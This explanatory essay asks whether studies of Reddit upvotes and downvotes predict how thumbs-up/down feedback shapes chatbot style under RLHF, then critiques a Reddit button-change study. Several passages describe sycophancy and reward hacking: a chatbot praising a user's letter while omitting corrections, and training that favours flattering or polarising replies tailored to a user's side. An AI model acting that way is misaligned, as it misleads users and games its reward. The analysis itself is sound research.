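# Do the effects of upvotes and downvotes on online comments predict how thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback shapes language models?

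## Votes on comments and ratings on chatbot replies

Many online forums let readers upvote or downvote comments, and chatbots such as ChatGPT have similar thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. Researchers have studied for more than a decade how forum votes change the way people write. Chatbot developers collect their users' clicks and sometimes train the next version of the model on them. If both kinds of feedback change writing in the same way, researchers could use the forum studies to predict how a chatbot trained on clicks will write. That depends on how similar the two settings are, which is easiest to see by following one comment and one reply from beginning to end.

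### A comment on Reddit

Much of this research was done on Reddit, a forum made up of "subreddits", single-topic communities that users set up and moderate. Suppose someone in a city's subreddit comments on a news story about cuts to bus route 9.

Other users then vote on the comment. Each has one vote and can switch it later. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes give a score of 8. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, an upvote means the voter likes the content or at least thinks other people should see it. The score does not distinguish between these two judgements.

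Votes then help decide where the comment ranks among its siblings, the other replies to the same post or comment, as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes. The simplest rule ranks comments by net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. In 2009 Reddit introduced a rule that uses the share of upvotes and ranks comments lower if they have few votes. Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) reprints an explanation of it by the cartoonist Randall Munroe. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, despite a net score of 9 against 20, while a comment with a single upvote stays near the bottom. One standard formula of this kind, the lower end of a 95% Wilson confidence interval for the upvote share, gives the three comments 0.62, 0.54 and 0.21.

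Without downvotes, every comment has an upvote share of 100%, so the formula ranks comments only by their number of upvotes, and the comment with 40 goes to the top. Changing the buttons can therefore reorder the page even if people write the same comments.

A higher position brings more readers. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for about 11 months and found that moving up the feed led to more comments on a post. They studied posts, so it is a plausible guess that the same holds for single comments within a thread.

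Commenters see the scores on their comments. Votes also count toward an account's "karma", a reputation score, as Android Authority's *What is Reddit karma and how do you get it?* (2022) explains. Too little karma could keep a new user out of a discussion. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reported in August that Reddit wants to rely on karma less because it also blocks genuine newcomers.

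The author may then write another comment. An author effect is a change in how the same person writes after receiving feedback or after the voting buttons change. A composition effect is a change in the average comment because different people are writing, or because some write more and others less. For example, if the rudest users leave, the average comment becomes more polite even if everyone who stays writes as before.

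### A reply from a chatbot

Suppose the same person asks a chatbot whether a letter to the city council about route 9 is any good, and the chatbot replies with praise and two corrections. The person can then leave binary feedback, a single mark of approval or disapproval, on that reply.

Users usually leave no feedback. On Meta's chatbot, they can press on a reply to give it a heart, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of messages that receive one at about 0.1%. Feedback is also uneven within a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot training at Meta, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the final, concrete answer, so the question gets no credit even though it may be why the answer was good.

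When a user rates a chatbot's reply, the company can usually use the surrounding conversation as well. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID, and may train on it. Both companies write that they "may" train on this data, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these ratings are used in training.

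Han and colleagues do describe a full run. They labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a 0 could mean that the user disliked the reply, was happy with it, or never finished reading it. From these labels they built a set of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share of hearts to 10%. With one heart per thousand replies, a model can be right 99.9% of the time by always guessing "no heart". They used this set to train a reward model, which predicts human approval and produces a score that developers then use to train the chatbot.

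The next step changes the chatbot itself. Engineers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a distribution over possible replies, in which some replies to a prompt are likely and others rare. In Han and colleagues' set-up, the policy produced four replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty limited how far the policy could drift from its starting point. The reward combined helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, safety, with 0.3, and hearts, with 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Users then talk to the new model and click on some of its replies, and the process can repeat.

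In this loop, the policy is trained on the reward model's predictions of clicks for replies that no user has seen, not directly on users' clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, in a GPT-4o update that the company began to withdraw within days.

### One rating or a choice between two

Both cases are variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's replies and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

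In the usual version the preferences come from paid annotators who see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the Bradley–Terry model as the common way to handle such choices. Write r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to prompt x, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then

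P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

For a single click, the corresponding formula has no subtraction:

P(user approves of y) = σ( r(x, y) ).

Because the single-click formula has no subtraction, a reward model can fit the clicks better by learning which topics please people. For example, people who ask for a birthday poem might click the heart far more readily than people who ask about tax. Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to the birthday prompt changes the single-click formula but not the pairwise formula, where the constant cancels. A reward model therefore cannot learn from annotators' pairwise choices which topics please people. *CharacterFlywheel* reports this problem with positive and negative ratings. Their ratio differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that reward models could take a shortcut and detect the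 kind of request. A reward model that has learned only this is useless for choosing among four replies to one prompt.

When an annotator compares two replies and prefers one, the other is also always marked as worse, even if the annotator didn't dislike it. A thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't mark any other reply as worse. If developers also have no thumbs-down ratings, they need another source of contrast, and Han and colleagues used replies that users had not rated.

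Annotators also differ from users in that they follow guidelines and have no stake in the answer. The person with the letter to the council has a stake because they wrote the letter.

### The buttons and the style

A reaction scheme is the set of vote buttons a site offers, which may be upvotes only, upvotes and downvotes, or none. Reddit moderators have been able to choose the scheme for their own subreddits, and *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) compared schemes using communities that changed theirs. On other sites, the company decides. In June 2026, YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short-video service (Dent, 2026, *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed*). YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from poor sound to a matter of taste. It replaced the thumbs-up with a heart and kept a "Not Interested"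 control, so viewers can still express disapproval to the recommendation system.

The meaning of a missing vote depends on which buttons readers have. When they can upvote or downvote, those who don't vote have passed up the chance to object, but on an upvote-only forum the non-voters also include everyone who would have downvoted. The closest equivalent in AI is positive-only training, which strengthens approved replies and makes no separate use of disapproval.

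Discourse style is how someone says something, as distinct from what they claim. It includes tone, structure, support for claims, length and flattery. Style is the natural place to look for an effect of ratings on chatbots. Lambert describes the stage of training that RLHF dominates as "largely about style", in contrast to instruction tuning, which teaches format, and to training on problems with checkable answers.

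For forums, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues used three categories of political discourse from political theory. Deliberative discourse supports its claims with facts and structured reasons. A deliberative comment about route 9 might read: "Ridership fell only 4% last year, so halving the service will save little and strand the night shift." Civic discourse appeals to a shared identity and calls for specific joint action: "We all depend on this bus, so let's go to Tuesday's council meeting and ask for the late service back." Demagogic discourse is emotional and unsupported, and it sets groups against each other: "The downtown elite despises people like us and always will."

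Despite the similar words, "civility" is different from "civic" and means the absence of insult, contempt and toxic language. "I see this differently, but thank you for explaining" is civil but contains no argument. The sentence about ridership would still contain a fact and a reason if it began with "you idiot". Demagogic writing can also be free of swearing, as in one of the study's training examples: "You socialist guys sound like superior human beings. I'm really impressed." Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues therefore treat civility rules as part of a subreddit's moderation and control for them when measuring discourse.

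The measures of these ideas are narrower than the theory. In the statistical model that best fitted the Reddit comments, the civic score depends mainly on collective rhetoric, meaning words such as "we" and "our" that promote group membership. Collective rhetoric has a loading of 0.89, where the loading expresses how strongly a feature goes with the score, while calls for specific action have a loading of only 0.19. A rise in "civic discourse" on Reddit may therefore be little more than a rise in collective rhetoric.

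These political categories do not cover sycophancy, a chatbot style problem that involves agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A chatbot would be sycophantic if it told the letter-writer that the letter is perfect and left out the two corrections. If such praise wins more thumbs-up, it is also reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose.

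### What "predict" could mean

The proposed correspondence runs as follows.

| On a forum | In chatbot training | What the two have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Model (the policy) | Produces the text |
| Voter | User | Approves, disapproves or stays silent |
| Score | Reward | Turns reactions into a number |
| Site ranking | Training objective | Gives high numbers their consequences |

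The bottom row is the weakest comparison. Ranking sorts comments that already exist, and commenters can ignore it, whereas a training objective changes the model that writes the replies.

The claim that forum findings predict chatbot style can mean several things. The weakest version is only about the direction of a change. For example, if hiding the downvote makes forum comments more deliberative, then training without the thumbs-down should make chatbot replies more deliberative too, whatever the mechanism. Such a prediction can come true by chance, since a style measure can only rise, fall or stay the same.

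A stronger claim is that votes and ratings change behavior through the same mechanism, for example because disapproval tells a writer what to stop doing. If a forum improved only because its angriest members left, which is a composition effect, the finding would not carry over to a single model under training, which has no members to lose. This would be true even if the chatbot happened to improve too. Predicting the effects of feedback in cases that no forum has tried would also require knowing the mechanism.

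The strongest claim is that a given change of buttons shifts style by the same amount in people and in models. That claim needs a common scale, which the main Reddit study does not provide. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues caution that their scores are not comparable even between their three kinds of discourse, or between different changes of buttons.

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one model on clicks from the same group of users, one with approval only and one with both buttons, and keep a third copy that gets no click training. They would then grade the replies with the same measures that researchers apply to forum comments. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence has to come from separate sources: forums that changed their buttons, people who received votes, training experiments that used approval or disapproval alone, models that developers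 trained to win votes, and chatbots that companies trained on real clicks. Each covers only one part of the table.

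## What learning theory predicts when disapproval cannot be expressed

Without a direct test of what happens when there is no thumbs-down button, we can start with the formulas that developers use in training. Under these formulas, the button would hardly matter if every user rated every reply. It matters because most users don't leave ratings, and a system that records only approval gives a reply the same score whether the user disliked it or just didn't rate it.

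### If every user rated every reply

For the update that makes high-scoring replies more likely, developers often use some form of policy gradient. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive the formula, which for a whole reply comes to

average update = E[ (R(y) − m) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make reply y to prompt x more likely. R(y) is the reward, and E is an average over replies the model itself writes. The baseline m is usually the average reward. The update makes replies with rewards above m more likely and those with rewards below m less likely. The formula doesn't use the derivative of R, so a person's click can serve as the reward.

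Subtracting m makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so pushing every reply up equally hard leaves the probabilities unchanged. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that any baseline works as long as it doesn't depend on the reply.

Now suppose that every reply gets a rating and 70% of the ratings are positive. If a developer codes them as 0 and 1, the average is 0.7, so an approved reply gets a push of 0.3 and a disapproved one a push of −0.7. A 0 therefore works as a penalty when most replies earn a 1. If the developer codes the ratings as −1 and +1, the average is 0.4 and the pushes are 0.6 and −1.4. These are twice as large, and halving the step size cancels the difference.

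Decugis and colleagues also split the update into a part that makes successes more likely and a part that makes failures less likely, and show that on average both parts move the model in the same direction. So if everyone rated, a developer who kept only the thumbs-up would move the model in the same direction as one who kept only the thumbs-down.

Real training runs depart from this average. In training on programming problems, Decugis and colleagues found that giving extra weight to successes made the model's choice of next word more predictable, while giving extra weight to failures made it more random. Making a reply more likely concentrates probability on it, but making it less likely frees probability that could go to any other reply. Their rewards came from checkable answers, and it is a guess that ratings of style would have the same effects.

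The argument also assumes fresh replies, whereas users' clicks rate replies that an older version of the model wrote. With stored ratings of −1 and +1, the simplest version of the update keeps pushing a disapproved reply down even after the model has stopped writing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this eventually ruins the model unless something limits it. Training on fresh replies avoids this problem, because a reply that the model no longer writes is never pushed down again. If the developer codes the stored ratings as 0 and 1 and subtracts no baseline, the downward push disappears and the model only imitates the approved replies. This is stable but keeps the model closer to the old one. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that shifting the baseline by a constant can make training more cautious about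 replies that the stored data barely cover.

A reward model avoids much of this trouble because it can score new replies. In Han and colleagues' set-up, the update also depended on which of four replies scored highest, and doubling every score or adding the same amount to each doesn't change their order.

### What silence hides

A developer can record approval as +1, disapproval as −1 and silence as 0 if users have both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If users can only approve, as in Meta's data on hearts, the developer has to record both disapproval and silence as 0, and no rescaling can separate them.

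Let u be the share of readers who upvote a reply and d the share who downvote it. The average score then depends on the scheme:

- upvote-only: u
- net score: u − d
- rated replies only: u / (u + d)

The last rule describes a reward model that developers fit only to rated replies. The model estimates how likely a rating is to be positive, and this requires both buttons. Without downvotes, every reply scores 100%.

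Suppose many people ask a chatbot about the cuts to bus route 9, and it can answer in three ways. A measured reply gives the ridership figures and explains what the cuts would mean for night-shift workers. A flattering reply praises the user's view as perceptive. A polarising reply blames the downtown elite. The vote counts below are invented and are given per 1,000 readers of each reply.

| Reply | Upvotes | Downvotes | Upvote-only | Net score | Rated replies only |
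| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 30 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.857 |
| Flattering | 50 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.833 |
| Polarising | 60 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.545 |

The polarising reply ranks first by upvotes alone, the flattering reply by net score, and the measured reply when only rated replies count.

The upvote rate is the share of readers who react at all, multiplied by the share of reactions that are positive. Only 3.5% of readers react to the measured reply, but 86% of those reactions are positive. The polarising reply gets a reaction from 11%, of which 55% are positive. It gets more upvotes because about three times as many people react to it, which outweighs its lower share of positive reactions. An approval-only reward therefore partly rewards provoking a reaction, and it puts replies that people accept without comment at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues noticed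 that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which people seldom like.

Developers can weight downvotes differently from upvotes. If a downvote counts w times as much as an upvote, the score is u − w·d. In this example, the polarising reply scores highest when w is below 0.25, the flattering reply when w is between 0.25 and 4, and the measured reply only when w is above 4. The measured reply needs such a high w because the flattering reply gets 20 more upvotes and only 5 more downvotes. Downvotes discourage styles that many people object to, so they have less effect on flattery, which pleases most of the people who receive it.

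The measured reply wins under the third rule, but a small change in the votes would reverse this. If the flattering reply drew 8 downvotes instead of 10, 86.2% of its ratings would be positive, and it would narrowly come first.

### How far the model moves

Coming first does not mean taking over completely, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let b be the weight of that penalty. Cao and colleagues show that at the best trade-off between reward and drift, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every reply:

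r(y) − b · log( new share of y / old share of y ) = constant.

If one reply still had a higher value than the rest, the model could gain by writing it more often. Solving for the new share gives

new share of y ∝ old share of y × exp( r(y) / b ),

where the shares must add up to one. A constant added to every reward drops out again.

Suppose each of the three styles starts with a third of the replies, and b is 0.02. Counting only upvotes, the exponential is about 4.5 for the measured reply, 12.2 for the flattering one and 20.1 for the polarising one. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives that style's share after training. The last column shows the same calculation using the net score.

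| Reply | Before training | Upvote-only | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 33% | 12% | 28% |
| Flattering | 33% | 33% | 59% |
| Polarising | 33% | 55% | 13% |

Counting downvotes cuts polarising replies from 55% to 13%, while flattery rises by 26 percentage points and measured replies by 16. The model becomes less divisive but more sycophantic.

The direction of these changes means more than their size, since b = 0.02 is an arbitrary choice. Halving b, or doubling every reward, would raise the polarising share under upvote-only from 55% to about 71%. A second round of training on the same scores, starting from the new model, would do the same. This qualifies the earlier point about coding, because a developer who switches from 0/1 to −1/+1 must double b to end up with the same model. With rated replies only, b = 0.02 gives about 77% measured replies, 23% flattering replies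 and almost no polarising ones. But those scores are spread about ten times as widely, so the same penalty restrains the model far less.

Choosing the best of four replies would penalize lower-ranked styles more. If each style supplies a third of the candidates, about 80% of sets of four will include at least one reply in the top-ranked style, and that style will win however small its lead.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same exponential formula to replies that agree with a user's false belief. It proves that training increases such agreement exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(r/b) among the starting model's replies. Under light training, this condition reduces to agreeing replies having a higher average reward than correcting ones. A thumbs-down button therefore helps only if it reverses that gap. In the example, it only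 narrows the gap from 0.020 to 0.015. The change is also small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has little to amplify.

In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common. They studied rewards based on pairwise choices, but this part of the theory holds for any reward. Their remedy is to subtract a separate penalty for agreement, which adds information missing from the preference data.

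The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Everyone who reads a forum comment sees the same text, but a chatbot can often tell from the question which side a user is on, and it could blame the downtown elite only when writing to people who already do. The polarising reply would then keep most of its upvotes and avoid most of its downvotes, so the thumbs-down would protect against division less well than the table suggests.

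### How people respond to votes

People also learn from votes, and the same mathematics partly describes how. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about fashion and gardening. In their model, people compare the likes on a post with a reference level, which depends partly on the average reward so far, and adjust how long they wait before posting again. The model is a kind of policy gradient, and the reference level works much like the baseline m.

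The model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. They waited about 18% less between posts when their average reward was high. Lindström and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes and the number of likes changed halfway through. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so the likes influenced their behavior. But these results only concern when people post, and someone could post sooner without changing their style.

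Evidence on style comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, in which Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This fits reward learning, but the effect is small. Brady and colleagues also found that people adapt to the norms around them, and that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, respond less to feedback. A model in click training does not see what its peers write, so it has no direct equivalent of these norms.

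A lack of likes can be a penalty for people too. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* describes an experiment in which participants posted memes and then saw their likes drop. Adolescents felt worse afterwards than adults did. In the paper's model, mood falls whenever a post gets fewer likes than its author expected. People on an upvote-only forum can therefore still be disappointed, although they cannot tell whether readers disliked their comment or did not see it.

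Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, would make downvotes especially powerful. One downvote might hurt as much as two upvotes please, which corresponds to w = 2 in the example. An author who weighted votes this way would avoid the polarising comment, which would now score −0.040, but would still prefer the flattering one.

So far, studies of likes offer only weak evidence for a related asymmetry, that people learn more from disappointing results than from pleasing ones, or the reverse. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted several models to the posting of 2,696 Twitter users. A model with different learning rates for better and worse results than expected fit best in the first sample but not in the second, which they had held back as a check. In Brady and colleagues' first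 sample, disappointing feedback predicted less outrage the next day, but the second sample showed no reliable effect. Neither study included downvotes, and an explicit rejection may well feel different from a shortage of likes.

Turner and colleagues also found that both habit and reward shape when people post, and that frequent posters are the most habitual. The drift penalty similarly keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, but engineers choose the penalty's strength.

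Two other theories concern what a downvote means to its recipient. One is reputation repair, in which people who lose standing try to win it back, perhaps by adding a source or apologizing. The other is resentment. People who feel unfairly treated may write more angrily, vote down other people's comments or leave. Lindström and colleagues mention such negative reciprocity as a reason their model might not extend to downvotes if they were simply treated as negative likes.

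A model under ordinary click training shares one of these responses, reward learning. Developers can build in an equivalent of loss aversion by choosing w or by using a method such as KTO, which can weight approved and disapproved replies differently. The model has no standing among readers to repair during training, and the policy-gradient formula has no term for retaliation, only making a disapproved reply less likely. A chatbot may still write apologies or angry replies because it has learned from human text that contains both, and training will make these more likely if readers approve of them.

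When a forum hides the downvote, reward learning suggests that divisive writing will spread because it no longer draws downvotes, while the theory of resentment suggests that people will become calmer because nobody is punishing them. Only the spread of divisive writing can carry over to a language model.

### Predictions

Later evidence could confirm or refute the following predictions.

1. If every reply has a rating and developers train on fresh replies, coding the ratings as 0/1 or as −1/+1 should produce the same style, provided that they adjust the drift penalty to match. With stored ratings, the coding can matter.

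2. Upvote-only schemes should favor divisive writing. Forums that hide the downvote should see more demagogic discourse, and models trained on approval alone should write more replies that many people like and many others dislike. The prediction fails if divisive writing stays level or declines.

3. Downvotes should do little against flattery. Adding the thumbs-down to training, with the same weight as the thumbs-up, should leave sycophancy roughly unchanged or increase it. A clear drop would mean that users punish flattery far more often than the example assumes.

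4. Approval-only training should make models worse at things that users accept in silence, such as justified refusals, clarifying questions and plain correct answers. Models trained only on rated replies should show less of this.

5. If resentment is a strong force on forums, hiding the downvote should improve the writing of people who used to receive many downvotes. Models should show no matching improvement, so the forum result could point in the opposite direction from the model result.

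6. The effect on a model should grow as developers give clicks more weight or repeat the training. The effect on individual commenters should stay small, as it did for outrage on Twitter, because habits and local norms also shape what they write.

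## Reddit communities that changed their vote buttons

Between 2010 and 2018, the moderators of nine political subreddits hid the downvote button, and some also hid the upvote button. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared what people wrote under the different button arrangements. Demagogic writing fell when only the upvote remained, contrary to the second prediction above. The study covers a very large number of comments but few communities, and many other things changed in those years.

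The data consist of 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits. Nine of these subreddits changed their vote buttons and supplied 118 million of the comments, and the other 46 were possible comparisons. The data stop on 1 April 2018 because Reddit made a redesigned site the default the next day, and the moderators had customized the old site.

### How comments became scores

Two coders first labelled 4,500 comments by hand, using 13 labels such as "fact-related argument", "emotional language" and "we vs. them". They practised on the same 100 comments, and their agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.75 after they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then continued labelling until every label had at least 300 examples.

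Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues used these examples to train XLNet, a language model from 2019, to label the rest. Its accuracy was 0.72 on a separate set of 200 comments. It did worst on unsupported arguments, finding about two thirds of them.

Some labels are broader than they sound. A comment could count as fact-related if it contained a link, a relevant personal anecdote or a common-sense reason, and the coders did not check whether facts were true. "I take route 9 home every night and it's always full" would probably qualify. One team member had wanted to require a link to a source, but the team adopted the others' reading of the theory. Emotional language includes warm adjectives as well as swearing, satire and words in capitals.

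The theories are about three broad kinds of discourse, not 13 labels, and confirmatory factor analysis connects the two. It treats deliberative discourse, for example, as a hidden quantity, or factor, that makes certain features turn up together. Researchers decide beforehand which features may belong to which factor and then test how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data. Here a program added features one by one and kept the combination that fitted best, with these loadings:

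| Factor | Features and loadings in the best model |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberative | fact-related argument 0.74, structured argument 0.69, unsupported argument −0.20 |
| Civic | collective rhetoric 0.89, "we vs. them" 0.21, call for specific action 0.19 |
| Demagogic | emotional language 0.49, unsupported argument 0.24, judging who people are instead of what they do 0.17, "we vs. them" 0.13 |

The model fits well, but partly because it leaves out features that fitted badly. The best model omits empathy, in the sense of acknowledging another person's view, although political theorists expect deliberation to include it. In a larger model that kept more of the theory and fitted less well, empathy had a loading of −0.17 on the deliberative factor, so it went slightly with less deliberative writing. Counterarguments had a loading of about zero. A high deliberative score therefore means that a comment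 explains itself, not that the writer considered other people's views.

The scores don't measure civility either. The demagogic factor comes closest, since swearing counts as emotional language, but enthusiasm can raise it too.

The civic and demagogic factors are also negatively correlated (−0.56), so a rise in one and a fall in the other are partly the same change counted twice.

### Comparing two changes

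Suppose a city's subreddit hides the downvote, and the share of comments with unsupported arguments then falls from 12% to 9%. It might have fallen anyway, perhaps because an election had just ended. A similar subreddit that kept both buttons can show how much. If the share there fell from 10% to 8% over the same months, the estimated effect of hiding the downvote is

(9 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −1 percentage point.

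This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two subreddits would have moved in parallel if neither had changed its buttons, though they don't need to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether the two moved in parallel before the change, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

For each of the nine subreddits, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues picked one comparison subreddit that had plenty of posts and whose scores had moved similarly before the change. They paired r/politics with r/Liberal, for example, and r/vegan with r/Republican. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of the button change on a comment's score, controlling for the subreddit, the year, the comment's depth in the thread, and six kinds of moderation rule.

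They ran this separately for three changes of scheme. The numbers below are changes in the average factor score.

| Change of buttons | Subreddits | Civic | Deliberative | Demagogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both votes to upvotes only | 7 | +0.47 | +0.30 | −1.68 |
| Upvotes only to none | 6 | −0.94 | −0.64 | +0.53 |
| Both votes to none | 2 | −0.27 | −0.34 | +0.22 |

Compared with showing both vote buttons, hiding only the downvote was associated with more civic and deliberative writing and less demagogic writing. Hiding both buttons was associated with the opposite.

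In the abstract, and in that of the published version, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues group upvote-only subreddits with those that had both buttons and describe both as more deliberative and civic. This is consistent with the results, because both did better than subreddits with no votes. But neither abstract mentions that subreddits did better with only upvotes than with both buttons, which is the comparison that matters most for approval-only training.

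### What the numbers can bear

The changes are relative to the starting score. The demagogic score fell "1.68 times", which is possible because factor scores can be negative. A drop from 0.025 to −0.017, for example, would be 1.68 times the starting value. If the score had started at 0.25, the same drop would be only 0.17 times. A large number in the table may therefore mean only that the starting score was close to zero.

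This is one reason not to compare the numbers across rows or columns. Each row also covers different communities, and each factor has its own scale in the model. If the first two rows could be added, losing the downvote and then the upvote would leave a subreddit much less demagogic than at the start (−1.68 + 0.53 = −1.15), but the third row shows a rise of 0.22 when a subreddit loses both buttons at once.

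The raw shares are easier to interpret, and they changed modestly. When r/politics removed the downvote, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments, while fact-related and structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. When r/Conservative also removed the upvote, demagogic features rose from 13% to 16%. Collective rhetoric, the feature that dominates the civic score, fell from 3.3% to 3.1%, a drop of two comments in a thousand.

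These shares are not corrected for trends. Deliberative writing was declining in all the subreddits over the period, so the rise from 47% to 49% may understate the difference.

There is also a problem with the r/politics figures. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues again use r/politics as their example when discussing the move from both vote buttons to none, although it isn't one of the two subreddits in that comparison. Fact-related and structured arguments again start at 47%, and fall to 40%. Unsupported arguments rise from 5.8% to 7%, but the starting figure given a few lines earlier, for the same two buttons, was 11%.

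The discrepancy matters because a final share of 7% is a rise from 5.8% but a fall from 11%. If the starting share was 11%, unsupported arguments became rarer with each button removed, since their share was 9% under upvotes alone. The stated increase of 17% doesn't settle which figure is right, because going from 5.8% to 7% is an increase of about 21%. (The difference is 17% of the later figure.) Perhaps the 5.8% belongs to another subreddit, but the preprint's appendix has no raw shares to confirm this. The r/politics figures for unsupported arguments are best left out of any argument about removing both buttons.

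### Few communities and short periods

The first comparison includes 48 million comments, enough to make an average precise, but comments in the same subreddit share moderators, regular users and news. For estimating the effect of vote buttons, the sample is therefore closer to seven communities than to 48 million separate comments. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues allow for this by clustering their standard errors by subreddit, which treats comments from the same community as related. That correction tends to be unreliable with so few clusters, and the third comparison has only four, including the two controls.

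It is uncertain how many subreddits went from upvotes only to no votes. The text gives six, but in the appendix's table of dates, only r/Conservative, r/GenderCritical and r/politics have a period without votes after one with upvotes. In the same table, r/atheism and r/EnoughTrumpSpam keep the upvote until the data end.

Some periods are very short. r/GenderCritical had both buttons for only one month in the data, September 2013, so it has no monthly trend to match with another subreddit's. r/unpopularopinion lacked buttons for only about two months, and r/vegan for about five. Those two are the only subreddits in the third comparison, so the direct evidence that having no buttons is worse than having both comes from a few months in two communities. The table lists r/EnoughTrumpSpam as having both buttons from January 2010, more than five years before Donald Trump announced his candidacy,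 so the real period must have been much shorter.

The appendix plots the trends before the change for six of the nine pairs. It has no plots for r/GenderCritical, r/EnoughTrumpSpam or r/unpopularopinion.

The dates create a bigger problem for the second comparison. In all three subreddits listed in the table as losing the upvote, the upvote-only period was in 2013 and 2014, and the period without votes was from 2014 to 2018. The second period includes the 2016 American election and Trump's first year in office, when political writing might well have become more demagogic whatever the vote buttons were. The comparison subreddits remove this effect only if the election changed both groups by the same amount, which is hard to believe for r/Conservative and its partner, r/democrats.

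Some pairs in the first comparison have a similar weakness. For example, r/ukpolitics hid the downvote in January 2015, so its upvote-only period includes the Brexit referendum, but it was paired with r/AmericanPolitics.

### Buttons hidden by page styling

Moderators could hide the downvote arrow by editing the subreddit's style sheet, a file that controls how a page looks in the browser, but they could not switch off downvoting itself. Yarosh's *Down with Downvotes* (2017), an analysis of subreddits' own debates about the change, describes how people could still downvote with keyboard shortcuts or on their phones. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an anonymous and undated draft, points out that readers could also get the arrow back by turning off a subreddit's styling.

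A randomized trial on r/politics, reported in 2018, had the same limitation. One commenter in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a discussion of the trial on the forum Tildes, noted that 55% of users were on mobile devices and estimated that the change had reached less than 40% of voters. The study's dates above may also be wrong. The study lists r/politics as a subreddit without votes from December 2014 onwards, but the trial worked by hiding the downvote button, so readers presumably still had one when the trial began.

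An "upvote-only" period therefore had fewer downvotes rather than none. Comments could still have negative scores, and the ranking still counted the remaining downvotes. These came from phone users and from people determined enough to get around the styling, who may not vote like everyone else. As more people moved to phones, the same style sheet would have hidden the downvote button from a smaller share of readers.

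The anonymous draft conjectures from its own results that, if losing the button improves writing, removing it completely should have a larger effect than the partial removal on Reddit. But a large change after a weak intervention is also more suspicious, because something else may have caused it.

The draft paper *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* examines the same kind of change, mostly outside the earlier study's political focus. It compares 96,386 comments in 21 subreddits before and after moderators hid the downvote button. The hypothesis was that people who could no longer downvote would write negative comments instead. But posts received about 24% fewer comments, and both negative and positive language became slightly weaker. The overall balance of sentiment did not clearly change.

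That roughly agrees with the fall in demagogic writing, which relies mainly on emotional language. But the before-and-after analysis has no comparison subreddits, and some of its statistics are inconsistent. For positive language, the t value is −1.5 but the p-value is below 0.0001. A second set of measures, based on the pleasantness and intensity of words, showed no clear change.

### The moderators' reasons

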